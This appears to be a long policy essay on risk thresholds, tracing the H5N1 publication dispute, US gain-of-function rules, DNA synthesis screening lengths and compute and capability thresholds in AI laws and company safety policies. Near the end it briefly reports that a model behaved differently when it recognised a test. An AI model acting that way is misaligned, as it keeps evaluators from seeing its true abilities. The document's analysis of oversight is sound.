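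In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. According to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the board feared both bioterrorism and an accidental release. The board's advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back.

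On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they extended and which lasted a year. The pause gave governments time to discuss safety, but the two papers were already written.

Removing details from the papers raised the question of who should receive those details. Health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating had good reason to want the full results, and some of those countries had supplied virus samples. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to send the details only to those who needed them.

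The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further review and revision. According to a statement quoted by MDedge, a medical news service, the papers still raised dual-use concerns, but new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation". For example, Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Board members also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds.

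Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the NIH had arranged the meeting to produce the result it wanted. The manuscripts and the board's options had both changed since the first recommendation, so the reversal does not prove that the first recommendation was mistaken. In December the board could recommend publishing a partial version, assuming the government would find a way to share the rest. By March that looked impractical, so the board had to choose between full publication and none. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, announced that the government accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

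### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European Union rules required a licence to export technology related to certain dangerous pathogens, and Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had taken the Dutch government by surprise, and the licence seemed to be the only instrument available to it.

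Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012.

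Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. The European rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges interpreted the exemptions strictly and held that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

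In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the 2013 ruling, removing it as a precedent. The court found that there had been nothing for the lower court to settle, because Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it. It did not decide whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

The two research groups faced different export rules when they submitted similar papers. American rules exempt a manuscript that its author submits for open publication, so Kawaoka could send his from Wisconsin to *Nature* in London without a licence. The European exemption covered only information that was already public, which excluded new results. The Dutch licensing process delayed Fouchier by weeks and did not change his paper, but officials could have refused the licence.

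### From lists to outcomes

The US government issued its own policy on 29 March 2012, the day before the board announced its reversal. Under the policy, a project needed extra review if it involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A companion policy in 2014 gave universities a formal role in the reviews.

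In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain "gain-of-function" studies on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. Such studies give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a separate review for work expected to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The term meant a pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death.

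A policy published in May 2024 brought the two approaches together. Category 1 combined a much longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes. Category 2 covered work that could make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, and required review by the funding department as well as the university.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Officials took more than a year to produce the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is dated 20 July 2026. The White House released it on 28 July.

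| Policy | What triggers it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents or toxins, and one of seven effects | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious illness | Department review before funding |
| 2024, Category 1 | Longer list of agents, and one of nine outcomes | Review by university and funding agency |
| 2024, Category 2 | Pathogen with pandemic potential that could become more dangerous | Additional department review |
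| 2026 | Any biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible serious harm to society | Funding ban, or outside review if the risk is uncertain |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy include greater harmfulness, easier spread, resistance to treatment, a change in the range of hosts, and the revival of an extinct agent. Under the last of these, a new version of the 1918 project would be ineligible for federal money. The policy also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use.

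An outcome counts only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or large trade losses for farmers. The government will not fund a project that seeks such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of producing one. A project that has only the potential to produce one can still receive funding after an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. "Potential" means that experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood".

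Nobody has defined "substantial" or "non-trivial" numerically, so two virologists could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of a bad result and disagree about whether the government may fund it. A footnote makes the limit even less clear by instructing readers to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical products against its possible harm, although the policy describes the banned research as having risks that always outweigh its benefits.

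Scientists who wanted stricter rules have criticised this vagueness too. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were so broad that the ban would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

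The critics can point to the 2025 order, under which officials suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody research. Those decisions came before the new definitions and the independent board, which may make later decisions more selective. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. The deadline for that guidance is unclear because the policy allows 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, which means mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

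### Who judges, and when

A biologist can check a list of agents before writing a grant proposal, and so can a university administrator with no training in virology. But a list covers only the dangers that people foresaw when they wrote it. The 15 agents listed in the 2012 policy did not include the SARS coronavirus or mousepox, so the policy would not have covered the mousepox experiment that started the debate.

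A threshold based on what a pathogen can do would cover unlisted pathogens. For transmissibility, the obvious threshold is an average of one new infection per infected person. An outbreak grows above that number and dies out below it, much as a nuclear chain reaction does. If each infected person infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one case will produce about 0.1 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If each infects 1.2 others, the tenth round will produce about 6 new cases and the twentieth about 38.

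Nobody can measure that number for a new virus without letting it spread among people. Researchers use ferrets as a proxy, but a reviewer who wants to decide before the experiment has to predict the ferret result too. Severity is just as hard to predict. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of work on such flu viruses in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated in reply that the expected wait for one was more than 33 billion years. Their figures differ by a factor of at least three million, mainly because they disagreed about how well the safety measures in his laboratory would work. A numerical limit on expected deaths would not have resolved that disagreement.

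Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher applying for funding must first state in writing whether the project could meet the definitions. If it might, a university committee of at least five experts helps assess the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, the independent board then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements from researchers who reported no concern.

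The lead researcher knows the work best but also has the most to gain from a favourable assessment. However, anyone who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, so a cautious scientist may report harmless work or choose another subject.

Any advance review would probably have missed the mousepox result, because the team did not expect it. To catch such surprises, the 2026 policy requires researchers to reassess their work continuously. If an experiment may have crossed the policy's threshold, they must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Stopping could prevent further experiments, but the researchers would already know the result, and the policy does not forbid them to publish it. Funding terms can require them to alert a journal before they submit a paper, and the government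 suggests that editors consider a stricter review.

### A minimum length for DNA screening

Biologists can order DNA from companies that build it to a sequence the customer sends. These companies can screen an order by comparing its sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. The screening rules set a threshold for the length of the sequence, measured in nucleotides, the chemical "letters" of DNA and the related molecule RNA.

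It is hard to tell where a very short DNA sequence comes from. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of ten letters, and each should occur by chance about 3,000 times in the three billion letters of the human genome. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 letters, so chance matches at that length almost never occur. A minimum length for screening also spares routine work, because the primers that laboratories order in huge numbers for everyday tests are usually 18 to 30 letters long.

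False alarms still occur above 50 letters because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives, and because screening programs flag near matches so that changing a few letters does not hide a sequence. Three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein, so 200 letters describe up to 66 building blocks and 50 letters only 16. The shorter stretch gives a reviewer much less evidence for deciding whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or its harmless cousin.

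Suppose a company receives a million DNA orders a year, of which ten are dangerous, and its screening catches all ten. If it also flags 1% of the harmless orders, staff must review about 10,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. If screening shorter sequences raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, they must review about 30,000. If each review takes half an hour, the work grows from about 5,000 hours a year to 15,000, and more customers wait for their DNA.

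Companies and officials have disagreed about how much of this judgement to automate. The first federal guidance, issued in 2010, let companies check only the closest match in a public database. Members of an industry consortium instead had a person examine the whole list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government knew that scientists had criticised its method, but thought it would be hard to write clear criteria for when a person should step in. To reduce unnecessary work, the 2024 rules let companies exempt sequences with no known connection to disease or toxicity.

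The 2010 screening guidance was voluntary and had suppliers check stretches of 200 nucleotides. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Suppliers were to keep the 200-nucleotide standard until 13 October 2026, when a stricter 50-nucleotide standard would replace it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Executive Order 14292 required agencies to revise or replace these rules before that date.

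The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Researchers with federal life-science money must buy DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified program has not approved, except in limited offline use. The rules take full effect in October 2027, about a year after the 2024 rules would have lowered the limit.

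The minimum length for DNA screening has to fall as technology improves, unlike export limits on computers, which had to rise. Laboratories are getting better at building long sequences out of short pieces, so a given minimum length protects less each year. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an update from the funder Sentinel Bio, concludes that screening at the length of whole genes is no longer enough on its own. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on screening ever shorter fragments.

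王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about buyers who spread small orders among several suppliers. Lowering the minimum helps only partly, because each supplier still sees only its own orders. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* recommends both cutting the minimum to 50 and having suppliers share information.

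The new rules have larger gaps than the choice of length. Private laboratories and companies without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Gronvall notes that the rules exclude benchtop machines already in use and that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST must also write standards and test suppliers with no guarantee of extra money. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI wants Congress to merge them early in 2027. Large American suppliers support such a law because companies that screen now compete with rivals that save money by not screening.

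### Restricting data used to train AI

AI models trained on biological data can predict what a protein does or propose new proteins. AI companies have their own thresholds for biological risk, but these apply to models that already exist. Some researchers would prefer to withhold a small amount of the most hazardous training data.

In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. Its developers voluntarily left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As a result, the model performs poorly on those viruses, which makes it less useful for vaccine work. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public data. Withholding data from a model therefore does little if people can download both the model and the data.

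In October 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could escape DNA screening. They had already helped suppliers to improve their screening software. They published the main findings but left the sensitive data and code with an international biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see them. This was a trial of tiered access, under which users must meet stricter conditions to see more sensitive material. The American board wanted a similar arrangement for the H5N1 papers in 2011, but no such organisation was ready to run it.

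In *Science* in February 2026, a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins proposed a general system for sorting biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open. The strictest controls would apply to new measurements that connect a pathogen's genes with properties such as how easily it spreads, and approved researchers could work with these data on secure computers. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, likewise treats governing biological data as a separate task from governing AI tools and DNA screening.

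Supporters of open science object that the hazardous data are also valuable for defence. In January 2020 scientists began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome being published. The 2026 proposal would leave most genomes open, but vaccine designers also need to know which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, and an attacker could use the same information. Open-data researchers also fear that approval would take too long during an outbreak, that other teams could not check published results, and that laboratories in poorer countries would supply samples and then have to ask foreigners for access to the data.

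How much these objections matter depends on how narrow the top levels remain and how quickly applicants get an answer. The case for control is stronger for data that nobody has produced yet, because a government or funder can set the terms before any copy exists. The US government's July 2026 policy does not yet impose such limits. It allows funding for purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. The ban or review applies once a researcher proposes to make the agent in a laboratory.

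## Compute and capability thresholds for AI models, 2023 to 2026

Biosecurity researchers can name the data that worry them most, but no regulator could pick out which of the trillions of words used to train a general-purpose AI model make it dangerous. Since 2023, legislators have mostly set thresholds by the amount of computation a developer uses in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication.

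Training computation appealed to policymakers for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while there is still time to take precautions. It is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out students, most universities and nearly all start-ups. Models trained with more computation have also usually been more capable across a wide range of tasks.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the hardware is easy to detect, withhold and count, and that few companies make it. An appendix compares computing power with uranium. Inspectors can count chips much as they weigh uranium, but the amount of computing power indicates danger less reliably than the amount of uranium does. The physical properties of uranium-235 do not change, whereas what a developer gets from 10²⁵ FLOP depends on its data and methods, which keep improving.

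### Estimating the computation

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

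In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives an estimated training compute of 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 38% of the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws.

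Chip use provides a rough check on this estimate. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of time on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the American threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Meta put their useful output at 38% to 43% of the peak. That gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the first estimate. An inspector who knew only how many chips Meta had used, and for how long, could have overestimated the total by a factor of about 2.5 and wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the threshold.

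### What each line triggers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first of these thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, which no known model had then reached. Developers planning a larger training run had to tell the government about the plan, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a small model can be dangerous if it is trained on dangerous data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

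The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computation suggests, and the European Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines only who has to make the argument.

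California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics feared that a threshold based on computation alone would cover routine work and miss small models that reached worrying abilities more efficiently. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training.

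SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold but made the consequences much lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two bills. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. SB 53 allows 15 days and caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

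New York and Illinois adopted the same revenue threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois, like the other two states, places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Measure | Line | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological sequence models | Reports to the government on training, security and tests |
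| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ and $500 million revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Duties similar to California's, heavier above $500 million revenue, under the state's emergency management agency |

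Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European compute threshold but none of the American ones. The difference matters less than it seems, because none of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that developers write, publish and follow.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) started from the same number, and the version drafted in July 2026 adds tiers based on revenue and AI spending. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed private organisation to assess its risk controls. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an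 essay on the bill, estimates that about five companies belong in the top tier. It also supports having no revenue floor for the basic reporting duties, since a laboratory with wealthy investors and no sales could otherwise train a frontier model without being subject to them.

Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision would let the government block dangerous models, but that it contains no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. Blocking a model is far more severe than requiring a report, so officials would need better evidence for it than a count of computing operations.

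### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Commerce Department also used training computation to restrict model exports, adding an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence for every destination. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories could use an exception for most destinations if they stored the weights securely. Officials would generally have refused applications for other destinations. The rule also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American controls.

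Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt, as published technology generally is. The department judged that the models' benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. The department reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model if they could download a better one. It measured power by training computation, so the threshold could rise without a new rule. In effect, controls began at 10²⁶ operations or at the computation used to train the most powerful open-weight model, whichever was higher. At the time, the 10²⁶ figure applied because Llama 3.1 405B had used only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If somebody had then released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, closed models below that figure would have become exempt. Gibson Dunn also expected the department to raise the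 10²⁶ figure over time.

This automated the old test of foreign availability, and it would have avoided the long delays that left computer export limits out of date. Oddly, though, a Chinese company could have loosened American controls by publishing a very large model. An efficient open model trained with only 3 × 10²⁴ operations would not have moved the threshold, however capable it was.

The control on model weights was never tested in practice, because it was part of the same package as the country tiers for chips, and the Trump administration abandoned the whole package in May 2025. The Commerce Department said the package would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

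### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the use of compute thresholds. They call training compute the best tool available for identifying models that may be risky, so that officials can examine them more closely, but they do not want it to determine how regulators then respond. Regulators could combine it with capability tests or a model's number of users. Heim and Koessler consider it "misguided" to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, because the two serve different purposes.

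*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) supports compute thresholds, arguing that a badly placed one causes only some unnecessary paperwork if developers who cross it just have to register their models. Rules that stop a company from releasing a model need careful cost-benefit analysis. The paper argues that computation and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well themselves.

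Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, outperformed within a year. The size comparison somewhat exaggerates her point, because Llama 3 had about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but was trained on over four times as many tokens, so its estimated training computation was about a fifth of Falcon's.

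Both sides accept that computation is an imperfect measure. They disagree about how quickly it becomes unreliable, a question that evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps to answer.

### Efficient training

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For this design, the formula counts only the parameters in use and gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on many standard tests. V3's training compute is a third of the European threshold, which Llama exceeds.

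The next month DeepSeek released R1, which it made by further training V3 in step-by-step reasoning. R1 performed about as well on mathematics tests as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. DeepSeek later said the extra training cost $294,000.

Estimates of the general trend in algorithmic efficiency vary. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when SB 53 became law would take 10²⁵ FLOP nearly four and a half years later at the slower rate, or a little over two years later at the faster rate.

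The largest developers keep spending more on training, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. It also forecast that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

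This growth has become a political issue. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said the bill treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The forecast supports his general point that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will cover more developers over time, though it doesn't show that their models will be harmless.

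Raising the compute threshold would relieve small companies, but keeping up with more efficient training would require lowering it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act handled this badly because it told officials to consider efficiency gains when they reviewed the threshold every two years, but let them only raise it. A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the number of covered models steady, but it also rises as training gets more efficient, so a model that was dangerous last year could fall below it without becoming any safer.

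In SB 53, California's legislature included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### Distillation and reasoning at run time

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train a set of smaller models. One, based on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, so a student can become much more capable with little increase in its total training computation.

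Laws differ in how they count this work. The EU's AI Act includes the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data. California's definition mentions the original training run and later modifications, but not the computation that went into a teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million.

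Even a good definition of training compute can account for distillation only if the distillation is known to have taken place. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, some of their models' ability came from Claude, and the companies' training compute totals would not show this.

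Distillation is a weaker objection to using a compute threshold as an early filter, because someone must first train the teacher model, usually with a great deal of computation. If the threshold covers the teacher model, officials can learn of a new ability before copies that need less computation spread, although the threshold cannot stop those copies.

Reasoning at run time is a harder problem for thresholds, because a model with the same weights can perform at very different levels depending on how much computation it uses to answer. It can write out a long chain of steps before it answers, or try a question many times and pick the best attempt. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

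Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations on an answer of 1,000 tokens. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take a thousand times as much, or 8 × 10¹⁷, which is about one part in 47 million of the computation used to train the model. A user can therefore greatly increase the computation spent on one answer without approaching a legal compute threshold.

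*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. Legislators would find it difficult to add such a threshold because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, it would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know how much computation other people will use to run it.

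*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount of run-time computation, because returns level off until researchers find better methods. Training still determines how much a model can gain from extra run-time computation.

Hooker's criticism has therefore held up well against using any fixed compute threshold alone to decide whether a model is safe. DeepSeek-V3 appeared only five months after Llama 3.1 405B. But Heim and Koessler proposed using compute only as a filter, and the companies that train the largest models are still the most likely to develop a new dangerous ability first. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a reasonable way to choose who must publish a safety framework, though it would be a poor way to choose which models the government may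 block.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

The largest developers also set their own capability thresholds, defined directly by dangerous abilities. According to Rijo, OpenAI's policy tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with levels called "High" and "Critical". Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic published a policy in 2023 with safety levels loosely modelled on those of biology laboratories. When a model reaches a level, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters on answers or stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

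A company usually begins with cheap tests and adds expensive ones as a model improves. It may ask the model written questions about laboratory work, have specialists probe it for weeks, and compare people who use the model with people who use only the internet. Staff then judge whether the combined results reach a level that the company's policy describes in words.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such documents in detail, agreed with that judgement but doubted that the tests would give warning of a sudden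 jump in ability.

Such judgements are difficult even with good experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that together resembled building a virus from genetic material. Among those with help from AI models, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the core tasks, against 6.6% (about five of 76) of those who had only the internet.

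The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. So few people succeeded in either group that two or three more successes could have reversed the result. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI help multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A company with a threshold at "twice as likely to succeed" could not have told from this trial whether the models had crossed it. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

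Other errors are harder to quantify. Testers may fail to find the instructions or tools that bring out a model's full ability, so a low score may understate what it can do. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. However, a high score on written questions can overstate the danger, because laboratory work takes manual skill that a model cannot supply.

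One answer is to decide in advance how to treat a model when it is unclear whether it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it, because staff could no longer rule out that it did. The EU's presumption works in a similar way. This approach makes a company less likely to miss a dangerous model, but the safeguards may be unnecessary and sometimes block legitimate biologists.

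### Thresholds met by forecast

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in papers for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", and said it had not relied on observations of current ones.

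Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published an assessment based partly on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI help with the research. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

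If a company can treat a threshold as met on the basis of a forecast, it can prepare safeguards before it has a model that needs them. This helps when the danger may arrive faster than the tests. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and a company that is less willing to accept new duties could forecast slower progress. METR saw more evidence than the public did, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help others to accelerate. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves readers dependent on METR's judgement.

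### Who decides

Under a voluntary policy, the company that wants to sell a model also sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. It knows the model best, but it loses money if it finds a danger. It can also change its policy at any time, which lets it replace outdated tests but could also let it weaken the policy to meet a deadline.

SB 53 leaves most of these decisions with the company but makes some of them public. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should apply the law, describes it as relying on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check their claims. This approach suits a field in which the companies have most of the expertise, but it also allows two companies to set different thresholds for the same danger and each comply with the law by following its own.

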